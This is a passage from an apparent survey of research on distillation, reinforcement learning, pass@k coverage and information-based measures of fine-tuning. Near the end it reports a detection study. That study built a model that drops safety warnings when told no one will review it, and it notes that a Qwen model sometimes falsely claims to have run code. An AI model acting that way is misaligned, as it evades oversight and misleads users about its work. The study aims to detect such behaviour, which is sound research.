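Distillation raised the average scores on the two tests by 19.4 and 22.7 points, compared with 12.6 and 12.7 for reinforcement learning. Only distillation raised pass@64, which suggests that it extended the student's coverage, the share of problems it can solve at least once in many attempts. But the rise in pass@64 amounts to only one more problem on each 30-problem test. The starting model already solved all but three problems on one test and all but five on the other, so there was little room for improvement.

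The GPU hours cover only the student's last stage. They leave out the earlier distillation, which both runs share, and the teacher's training, which only the distilled student needs. If the teacher's training took T hours and it teaches n students, each student takes 1,800 + T/n hours. Distillation then takes fewer hours than reinforcement learning only if T/n is below 16,120. A hypothetical teacher whose training took 320,000 hours would have to teach at least 20 students. A company that has already trained a large model for other reasons can ignore T when it decides how to make a small one, but anyone estimating the total computation used to produce the ability has to include it.

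### Coverage with many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k curves before and after reinforcement learning to test whether it extends coverage. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. They tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and other models on programming and on problems with images. In mathematics, reinforcement learning started directly from the base model.

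The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. The next table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores as it trained on 2,000 competition problems, both on those problems and on 821 new ones.

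| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the loss in coverage on new problems came after step 150. After that, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the new ones, so the model was increasingly fitting a small training set. Training too long on too few problems may therefore explain part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7, close to the base model's 69.1. On MATH-500, all six scored slightly above the base model. These results are better evidence that reinforcement learning added little coverage than that it generally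 reduces it.

Results on individual problems are similar. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning it solved 19, all of them among the original 23. In a group of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. They used perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token of a text. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as those the base model was most likely to write. They concluded that reinforcement learning had only made the base model's existing ways of reasoning more frequent. This check covered just two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

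DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's traces. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's throughout. On AIME 2024, a model trained from the same base with reinforcement learning started with a large lead, but the base model overtook it when both were given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can "genuinely expand the model's reasoning capabilities", whereas current reinforcement learning methods cannot take a model beyond the reasoning capabilities of its base.

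They attribute the limit to how a language model explores. The model writes attempts that its pretraining makes likely, and almost anything far from these is nonsense and earns no reward. They suggest that a distilled model could be a better starting point for reinforcement learning, but leave open whether much larger runs would give a different result.

### A student taught only what it could already solve

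*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) investigated why distillation extends coverage but reinforcement learning does not. The experiments used two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, and the MATH dataset, which has 7,500 training questions.

The researchers first confirmed the pattern for reinforcement learning, which raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.6% to 74.2% but left pass@256 at about 97%. The gains came mostly from questions the base model already solved fairly often. Of 18 questions it had answered correctly one to four times in 256 attempts, 11 stayed in that range after training and 3 dropped to zero.

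The GRPO formula explains this. If all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. When the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly and samples eight answers, all eight are wrong 92% of the time. The parameter updates then come from easier questions, and they can make correct answers to the hard question even rarer.

For distillation, Kim and colleagues compared three versions of the 1.5B model:

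- the base model
- DeepSeek's distilled version, trained on 800,000 answers from R1
- a "reasoning-only" version, which they trained themselves on answers from QwQ-32B

For the reasoning-only version, the researchers sampled 256 answers from the base model for each training question and kept only the questions it solved at least once. QwQ-32B then wrote eight solutions to each of these questions, and the student learned from up to four correct ones. This was meant to show the student how a stronger model reasons without teaching it knowledge it needed to solve new problems.

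On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's version reached a pass@256 of 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the base model, whose score did not rise with 512 attempts. The reasoning-only version was more accurate than the base model, scoring 68% on MATH-500 compared with 60%, but it did not gain coverage. Its pass@k curve started above the base model's, then met it and in places fell below it. The reasoning-only version's successes fell to zero on 7 of the same 18 hard questions, compared with 2 for DeepSeek's version.

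Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation extends coverage only when it adds new knowledge, and that new reasoning patterns alone have about the same effect as reinforcement learning. They therefore call the usual comparison of the two methods "apples-to-oranges". Distillation adds resources from another model, while reinforcement learning has to work with what the model already has.

### Fine-tuning on the output of reinforcement learning

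Another experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison. They fine-tuned the 1.5B base model on answers from a copy of it that had gone through reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned the base model on up to eight of its own correct answers to each question.

| Model | Fine-tuned on answers from | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 64.0 | 62.6 |
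| Base model | Itself | 74.7 | 63.4 |
| Base model | Copy after reinforcement learning | 80.5 | 74.2 |
| Copy after reinforcement learning | None | 80.9 | 74.8 |
| Copy after reinforcement learning | Itself | 84.4 | 74.4 |

SFT on the copy's answers scored 74.2%, almost the same as the 74.8% from reinforcement learning itself. With the 3B model, SFT scored 64.5% and reinforcement learning 63.6%. Sharma and colleagues found a similarly small difference when GPT-4 supplied the information in both procedures. Here, the base model gained 11.6 points through SFT, but the improvement originated in the copy's reinforcement learning, and no larger model wrote the answers.

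Training the base model on its own correct answers raised its score on new questions by only 0.8 points. This gain may be noise, since Kim and colleagues' measurements of the untrained model on this test range from about 60% to 62.6%. With the 3B model, training on the base model's own answers added 3.8 points, while training on the trained copy's answers added 9.6. Self-generated data often contains too many easy questions, but this experiment largely avoids that problem by limiting the number of answers per question.

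Kim and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning produced good answers missing from the base model's output. This seems to contradict Yue and colleagues, who found that the trained model's solutions were quite probable under the base model. The two results are compatible if the base model writes such solutions only occasionally. Selecting answers by their final result keeps every correct one, including any that are badly organized or right by luck, whereas reinforcement learning may have made better answers common.

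Format may also explain part of the gain. Kim and colleagues used a different prompt layout for the trained copy than for the base model, and Yang and colleagues' ten solutions showed how much format alone can raise a related model's scores. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning produced better training data, but not that the data contained anything new.

### The limits of pass@k as evidence

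Pass@256 is only a practical estimate of what Li and Liu call accessible support. If a model fails a problem in all 256 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. With 512 failures in 512 attempts, that limit falls to about 0.6%. A student whose success rate on a problem rises from 0.1% to 5% will therefore usually appear to have gained coverage, even though training only made a rare success more common.

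Lucky guesses cause errors in the other direction. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly at random would have a 23% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Real models don't guess so evenly, but a model whose answers vary more has more chances to be right by accident. Reinforcement learning usually makes answers less varied, so some of the coverage it appears to lose may have come from lucky guesses.

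Yue and colleagues checked whether guessing could explain their results. They removed the 12 of AIME 2024's 30 problems that the base model could sometimes answer correctly without any working, and the curves for the other 18 looked much the same. They also read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had answered correctly. Of the six problems they could judge for each model, the base model had at least one valid solution to five, and the trained model to four. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, although it makes differences of one or two problems hard to interpret.

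Kim and colleagues' main result on AIME 2025 also rests on a small difference. The distilled model's 70.0% and the base model's 56.7% correspond to 21 and 17 problems out of 30. Even if the distilled model solved everything the base model did plus four more problems, all four would favor the same model one time in eight if each were equally likely to favor either. The evidence is stronger because the distilled model also had better coverage on the 50 hardest questions of MATH-500.

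The difference in coverage is better supported than their explanation that new knowledge caused it. The filter for the reasoning-only version removed very few training questions, because the base model had solved 97.2% of them at least once. About 7,290 of the 7,500 questions remained, with at most about 29,000 solutions. DeepSeek's version learned from 27 times as many answers and a different teacher. Any of these differences, including the amount of training, could explain the additional coverage.

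The solutions left after filtering could also have contained something new. Suppose the base model once solved a geometry question by calculating coordinates, and QwQ-32B solves it with a theorem about circles. The question passes the filter, but the student may learn a theorem that it can use elsewhere. If so, the reasoning-only version received new knowledge and still gained no coverage, which would count against the explanation. A cleaner test would keep the teacher and the number of solutions the same and change only whether the base model could solve the questions.

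Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from small models, one subject and one family of reinforcement learning algorithms. A larger model may be able to improve on easy questions without losing the ability to answer hard ones.

### Claims that reinforcement learning can extend coverage

In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming. When a trained model newly solved a problem on a single attempt, they counted the improvement as "self-distillation" if the model had solved that problem in any of 16 attempts before this training, and as "capability gain" if it had not.

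Capability gains occurred at every size but were always a minority. Many of them could also be elicitation, because the test allowed only 16 attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing 16 times in a row, but it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. The result is therefore compatible with the findings of Yue and colleagues, whose base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

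Nath and colleagues also developed a method for problems on which the model fails every attempt. The model tries again with a hint and is then trained to succeed without it. GPT-4o wrote the hints using human-written solutions. The table gives averages over seven mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 58.1 |
| SFT on the human solutions | 40.4 | 53.8 |
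| Reinforcement learning | 49.3 | 67.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 51.0 | 70.2 |

The hints added 3.1 points to pass@16, and this part of the gain may be transfer because the hints drew on outside solutions. Reinforcement learning without hints had already added 8.9 points. SFT on the human solutions lowered pass@16 by 4.4 points, even though they could contain facts and methods that the model lacked. Evidently, outside information can fail to extend coverage if the model learns it in a form it can't use well.

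Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they sample 256 answers per training problem from the model to find the problems it rarely or never solves. A teacher writes structured solutions to a few of these problems. The researchers train the model on the solutions with SFT, then apply reinforcement learning. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

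In each round, the model learns from 20 to 43 teacher solutions before reinforcement learning begins. Cai and colleagues want these solutions to make some hard problems solvable, so that reinforcement learning has successes to reward. They compared the full method with the base model and with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with SFT on the teacher's solutions alone. The 9.8-point gain could therefore come from the teacher, from the reinforcement learning that its solutions made possible, or from a better choice of problems. Each model saw only 60 to 103 solutions over three rounds, so the teacher probably did not supply many facts. A few solutions could still teach a method or elicit one that the model seldom used.

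Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, scored 3.3% on AIME 2025 with one attempt and 10.0% with 256. In tests by Guha and colleagues, an older 7B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 38.0% on the same competition. A limit on answer length could have cut off the newer model's reasoning. If so, training may have raised its coverage partly by teaching it to finish within the limit.

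The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning varied widely around its average. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum method did. On MATH-500, it lowered a Llama model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%. These results make it hard to defend a general rule that reinforcement learning never extends coverage or always reduces it. Cai and colleagues also cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study that reports wider coverage after longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning.

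### New facts, new methods and coverage

Kim and colleagues claim that only new knowledge extends coverage. Tang and Yang's experiment appears to conflict with this claim, because a skill alone extended their students' coverage to unfamiliar trees. The students used only tables they already knew.

The conflict comes mostly from the word "knowledge". Kim and colleagues tried to exclude new knowledge by leaving out questions that the base model never solved. The teacher might have added either a fact or a method on those questions, and their experiment doesn't distinguish the two. The reasoning-only student saw how QwQ-32B handles questions that the student already had a working method for. Both results fit a broader rule that coverage grows when training supplies a fact or method that a problem requires and the student lacked.

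The training loss affects which of these the student can learn. DeepSeek's distilled models learned by SFT, so their higher coverage on AIME 2025 could come from either. The Qwen group trained its 8B student with on-policy distillation, which may be one reason average scores rose much more than coverage.

It is also unclear where R1 acquired the methods it passed on to the student. If reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond its base, as Yue and colleagues suggest, then R1's much larger base model must already have been able to produce any method that extended the small student's coverage. The credit would then belong mainly to the teacher's pretraining, and R1's reinforcement learning would only have made the method frequent enough to appear in its traces. But Yue and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters, with far less reinforcement learning than R1 received,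 so their results cannot settle how R1, with 671 billion parameters, acquired its methods.

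## Measuring how much information fine-tuning adds

In the experiments so far, the line between elicitation and new ability depended on how many attempts the researchers allowed the base model. Another approach is to measure how many bits fine-tuning has to add before the model reaches a given score. That number should be small if the base model already has the ability, and larger if fine-tuning has to supply what is missing.

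### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues based their restatement of the superficial alignment hypothesis on this idea. They describe a task T by its questions, how often each one occurs and a rule for scoring the answers. The complexity of reaching an average score of δ, given a model with parameters θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

Here P is any computer program that can use the model, and len(P) is its length in bits. Without a model, a program that solves 90% of school word problems would need rules for understanding English, planning a solution and calculating. With a good model, it might need little more than an instruction to work step by step. The hypothesis is that many tasks that are complex without a model need only a short program with a pretrained one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff for "short", so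 they plot score against program length.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the length and score of each, which gives upper limits on the complexity. These limits can show that a small amount of information was enough, but not that a large amount was necessary, because a shorter, untried program may exist.

Each program is a Python script plus a prompt, a set of training examples, or the weights of a small trained add-on to the model. Its size excludes the model itself and common software libraries. Each add-on weight takes 16 bits. The program stores text compressed with the model's own predictions, so a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. This is the SFT loss measured in bits, so text that the model would have written anyway adds almost nothing to the program's size.

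When a program contains training examples, it decompresses one batch, trains the model on it and uses the updated model to decompress the next. Later examples that resemble earlier ones therefore take fewer bits. The full mathematics training set of 395,000 examples compresses to about 3×10⁷ bits, or about 76 bits per example. Storing the changes to a 3-billion-parameter model instead would take about a hundred times as many bits, even at one bit per parameter.

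### What short programs achieve with Olmo 3

One test was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs used a prompt, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself. If this program was one of them, the compressed prompt took 82 bytes.

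Further gains required much larger programs. One of about 150 kilobytes brought the same model to 78.4%, and even the largest did not do substantially better. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. These results are good evidence that pretraining had supplied most of what the models needed for the two tasks.

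Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With random parameters, the best GSM8K score they could get from Olmo 3 7B was 1.1%. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about 5×10⁶ bits (625 kilobytes). After post-training, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits (1.25 kilobytes) added little to the score. Post-training therefore made the required program about 500 times shorter. The researchers interpret this as post-training making abilities from pretraining easier to reach.

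Post-training also raised the highest score for SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Easier access to what the pretrained model could already do does not explain this 24-point gain, unless the researchers missed a better program for the pretrained model.

The researchers point out that post-training for both models included training data for GSM8K and for IFEval, the other task in this comparison. This could partly explain the drop in program length, because a model already trained on a task needs less additional information to perform it. They added translation and a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another to separate this effect from the general effect of post-training.

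The comparison also covers mid-training, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues use "pre-trained" to mean the model at the end of the first training stage. Ettinger and colleagues report a GSM8K score of 75.5 for the Olmo 3 7B base model, which has gone through mid-training but not post-training. That is higher than the 67.6% that the best program got from the earlier checkpoint, although the two groups may have used different prompts. Some of the 500-fold reduction therefore probably came from mid-training, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote part of the data for that stage.

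### Bits in traces and bits in rewards

The same accounting gives a rough limit on how much a student model can learn from a distilled dataset. Suppose a teacher model generates 1,000 reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens each, and encoding them with the student takes an average of 0.5 bits per token. The traces then carry 1,000 × 5,000 × 0.5 = 2.5 million bits, or about 313 kilobytes. A 7B model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up about 45,000 times as much space. The student's abilities after such training must therefore come mostly from its earlier training, which favours the view that distillation elicits existing abilities.

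Rewards carry far less. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give the useful information in k attempts at a problem as k·H, where

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and p is the chance of success. When p is 50%, an attempt yields one bit on average, the most that a pass/fail reward can give. At 10% it yields 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. If the student makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, the rewards carry at most 16,000 bits, or 2 kilobytes. The student would need at least 2.5 million attempts to receive as many bits as the traces contain.

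But 2.5 million bits are enough to hold a new method or a useful set of facts. The five tables that Tang and Yang withheld from their student contain 500 random digits. Each digit takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so the tables take 1,661 bits in total, less than the program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. No base model could have learned these digits in pretraining. A short addition can therefore consist entirely of transfer, and the thousand traces have room for about 1,500 times as much.

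A high bit count doesn't prove transfer either. If the teacher writes in an unfamiliar style, the student has to learn its phrasing as well as its mathematics, so two sets of traces with the same methods can differ greatly in bits.

### Learning to reason with 26 bytes

Morris and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a model that would improve its reasoning. Standard LoRA trains at least 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

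W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest directions. The matrices P are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which different layers can share, so a few numbers can change the whole model.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, either by reinforcement learning or by SFT on the example answers. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

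| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. That is too little to store even one of Tang and Yang's tables, so the update cannot have added many facts. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge and the update only had to change its style, perhaps by making its answers longer.

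The test conditions may also account for much of the 15-point gain. In another set of results, which uses baselines from an earlier study, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning instead of 76%. A different prompt or method of extracting the final answer could explain the difference between the baselines. In that comparison, a 13-parameter update trained on harder problems reached 91.8%, a gain of only 3.6 points.

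The gains on harder tests are more convincing. Across six mathematics tests, the Instruct model averaged 40.3 before training, 50.1 with 13 trained parameters, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 with all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87%. In a mathematics model from the same family, training 196 parameters produced only 29% of the full gain. The Instruct model had already gone through post-training, so it may already have learned some of the needed skills before the experiment began.

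Qwen models also needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the kind of information the model has to store under each method. SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of an answer, including wording that has nothing to do with the mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on success, so the model has less to store. This explanation is plausible, but the SFT run used answers that the model did not write, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results could change if the model were trained on its own outputs.

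Small updates can also produce much of the improvement from full fine-tuning without reinforcement learning or a special design. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of the model. The finding holds across several model families and types of task, so it is not limited to Qwen or to school mathematics.

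### Short to write down, costly to find

A description can be short even when its content took many attempts to find. A 40-bit key fits into five bytes, but guessing it takes about 550 billion attempts on average. Morris and colleagues found their 13 numbers by having the model make four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, three times over, or 90,000 attempts. Anyone with the same starting model could now copy those numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and get the same score with no training. The description is equally short for both models, although only the first improved through its own training.

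Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the size of the finished program, not the process that produced it. They also set no limit on how long the program may run. A program of a few kilobytes could in principle play perfect chess by examining every possible game, although it would never finish in practice. Similarly, a short program could contain a few thousand problems with their answers and run reinforcement learning on the model for months. Under this definition, an ability the model gained through long search can look just as superficial as one it had from the start.

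Their own experiments show how the count omits a teacher's work. The GSM8K training examples came from MetaMathQA, which people and GPT-3.5 produced. According to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), GPT-3.5 expanded the training questions of GSM8K and another mathematics dataset into 395,000 examples. About 155,000 are new solutions that reach the correct answer, and 130,000 are reworded questions. In the rest, the student is given the answer and has to find a number from the original question. *MetaMath* (2023) reports that a 7B model fine-tuned on this data scored 66.5% on GSM8K, 11.5 points more than the best earlier open model.

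The better Olmo 3 predicts a solution, the less that solution adds to the length of a program that trains Olmo on these examples. GPT-3.5's training adds nothing, so the length would be the same if a schoolteacher had written the identical text. This matters little for the conclusion that pretrained models need only a short program, but it means the program's length does not measure how much of the gain depended on GPT-3.5.

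The teacher for instruction following was closer to the student. IFEval has no training set, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues had Olmo 3 32B Think write ten answers to each of about 15,000 prompts. They kept the correct ones and removed duplicates, which left 37,000 examples. The teacher had already learned to follow these kinds of instructions through reinforcement learning. All three pretrained models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10⁷ bits (1.25 megabytes).

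The teacher for the pretrained Olmo 3 32B was a later version of the same model. The student's program contains only the successful answers, not the failed attempts or the computation behind them.

### Counting the cost of learning

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure what happens during fine-tuning instead of looking for the shortest program. Their quantity, excess description length (EDL), is

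EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n·L_test(θ*)

The loss ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, using the model as it was just before training on that example. The first term adds up these bits over n examples. The second is the number of bits needed to encode n new answers using the final model, whose parameters are θ*.

Donoway and colleagues explain EDL with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the starting model and the training software. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She compresses each answer with the current model and sends it to Bob, and both then train their copies on it, so they end up with the same trained model. EDL is the total length of her messages minus the length the final model would need to encode the same number of new answers. This difference measures how much the model learned that helps it answer new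 questions.

Two invented cases show why this measure can distinguish elicitation from teaching. In both, a model trains on 1,000 examples, and the number of bits it needs per answer falls from 6 to 1. In the first case, the number reaches 1 after ten examples. In the second, it falls steadily throughout the run and averages 3.5.

| | Bits while learning | Bits under the final model | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
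| Quick drop | 1,050 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Steady fall | 3,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Tests before and after training would show the same improvement in both cases, but the second model had to absorb 50 times as much information. Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to resemble the first case. Total EDL is small relative to the improvement, and EDL per example falls as the training set grows, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement.

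They expect teaching to produce a large total EDL and a period in which EDL per example rises. A model may have to learn many separate pieces before it can generalize. If a task has 100 equally common pieces and each example shows one at random, covering them all takes about 519 examples on average. Until then, new examples keep supplying pieces the model lacks.

Donoway and colleagues also predict how small an add-on can be before it does worse than full fine-tuning. In elicitation, it starts to do worse at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter, and in teaching at more than 1 bit. An add-on with a million parameters could therefore absorb more than a million bits in teaching, but would fall behind at about 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation. The thresholds come from experiments, and Donoway and colleagues say their theoretical basis is still an open question.

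If the labels are random, the model may memorize them, but this doesn't help it answer new questions, so EDL stays near zero. This helps check that EDL measures learning that generalizes and not just the effort spent on training.

To explain how a single example can sometimes be enough, Donoway and colleagues argue that one label can settle many bits of uncertainty about which rule applies. A model might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example shows which kind of answer is wanted. They go too far when they suggest that a low-entropy label can carry more information on average than its entropy. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one predicts "yes" for a certain question. A "yes" then settles 10 bits, but it also takes 10 bits to encode because the model gave it a probability of only 1 in 1,024. Averaged over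 both outcomes, a yes-or-no label gives at most one bit.

### What EDL depends on

The experimental companion, *Bits That Count* (2026), reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in one example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

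Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment that bears directly on the question of credit, in which a model first learned multiplication in one notation and was then fine-tuned on a related task. The earlier training lowered the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. This strongly supports the measure, because the experimenters controlled what the model knew beforehand.

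EDL depends on the information already in the model when the run began, regardless of where it came from. If mid-training included a teacher's traces, as it did for Olmo 3, later fine-tuning on similar problems may look like elicitation.

Applying the measure to reasoning traces raises further difficulties. EDL changes with the learning rate and other training choices, so comparisons have to keep these fixed. EDL from the early part of a run can also reflect format more than ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens, but a student model trained on reasoning traces learns the method from the tokens before the answer, which also carry the teacher's style. The theory covers only SFT and would need further work to cover reinforcement learning.

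Comparing a model with a control can help show whether it is learning unusually easily. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used this comparison to detect behaviour that a model shows only in rare situations. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B to leave out warnings about obvious dangers when told that nobody would review its answers, and a control that always gave warnings. They made four more pairs for other behaviours. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt did not distinguish the models from their controls. But when the researchers fine-tuned only 5% of the parameters on examples that openly showed each behaviour, the model that already had the behaviour learned to show it more strongly than its control did.

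The difference between the two models depended on the number of trained parameters. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behaviour and the difference shrank. Kane and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Training 5% of the add-on's parameters brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search of prompts had not found in the model.

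These experiments concern how readily a model does something it can do, so they don't establish that the same test works for abilities. To use the test on a distilled student, researchers would need a control that lacks the teacher's method but is otherwise similar, and traces that differ in method but not in style.

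## The evidence on the superficial alignment hypothesis once teachers are counted

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets almost all of its knowledge and abilities from its own pretraining. Since LIMA, researchers have tested this mainly by varying the number of fine-tuning examples. Scores that keep rising with more examples suggest that the examples teach the model something, while good scores after only a few hundred suggest that it already had the ability. Both inferences depend on who wrote the examples and the base model's pretraining text.

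### Scores that rise with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on four kinds of task. They trained separate copies of the smaller models on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as each training set allowed, and scored them on standard benchmarks. The scores followed a power law:

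P = a·D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve gives 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500.

The table shows who wrote each training set. The last column gives the relative increase in Llama 3 8B's score from ten times as many examples, estimated from the fitted curves.

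| Task | Training set | Examples | Who wrote it | Rise from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 7,500 | People; a model added guiding questions | 35% |
| Questions that chain two facts | SubQA | 2,700 | People wrote the questions and checked the steps | 34% |
| Programming | StarCoder Self-Align | 10,000 | StarCoder2-15B, a code model | 10% |
| Instruction following | Conifer | 5,000 | GPT-4 | 21% |
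| Instruction following | Dolly | 15,000 | Employees of the software company Databricks | 12% |

The steepest rises came from GSM8K and SubQA, which rely mainly on human work. A stronger model can hardly explain these gains, so they are good evidence against the claim that a few examples are always enough. Dolly, which people also wrote, produced a much smaller rise.

The programming result is harder to interpret. StarCoder2-15B is about twice the size of the smaller students and specializes in code, so a student that improves when trained on more of StarCoder2's solutions may be acquiring what StarCoder2 learned in pretraining. That would show that the student's pretraining had left something out, but not that post-training can produce programming ability without a teacher.

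For instruction following, Raghavendra and colleagues attribute Conifer's advantage over Dolly to quality. Unlike Dolly's prompts, Conifer's contain detailed constraints like those in the test. But Conifer's answers also came from GPT-4, whereas people wrote Dolly's. Researchers could separate the effect of the prompts from that of the teacher by having people answer Conifer's prompts.

Even the gains from human-written examples could be elicitation. Raghavendra and colleagues report accuracy but not pass@k, so we can't tell whether Llama 3 8B could already solve many of the GSM8K problems occasionally before training. They argue that the examples taught reasoning, citing the fact that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples while reasoning errors kept falling. This rules out formatting as the cause of the later gains, but a model would also make fewer reasoning errors if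 it applied a familiar method more reliably.

The study also shows that preference judgments, the kind of evidence LIMA relied on, can mislead. Llama 3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet when GPT-4o judged the two models' answers, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics-trained model's on 0.24%.

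Another experiment used 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned both the base model and a copy that had already been trained to chain older facts on these events. The base model then answered 37% of two-step questions about the events correctly, and the copy answered 55%. They conclude that reasoning practice helps a model learn and use new knowledge.

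However, the practised copy already led by 27% to 12% before either model saw the events, so fine-tuning widened the gap only from 15 points to 18. The copy led by 71% to 34% when the prompt itself described the event, which is stronger evidence. GPT-4o wrote the sentences in the practice data that recall a fact before using it, so a teacher may have contributed to this gain too.

### Retraining only the output layer

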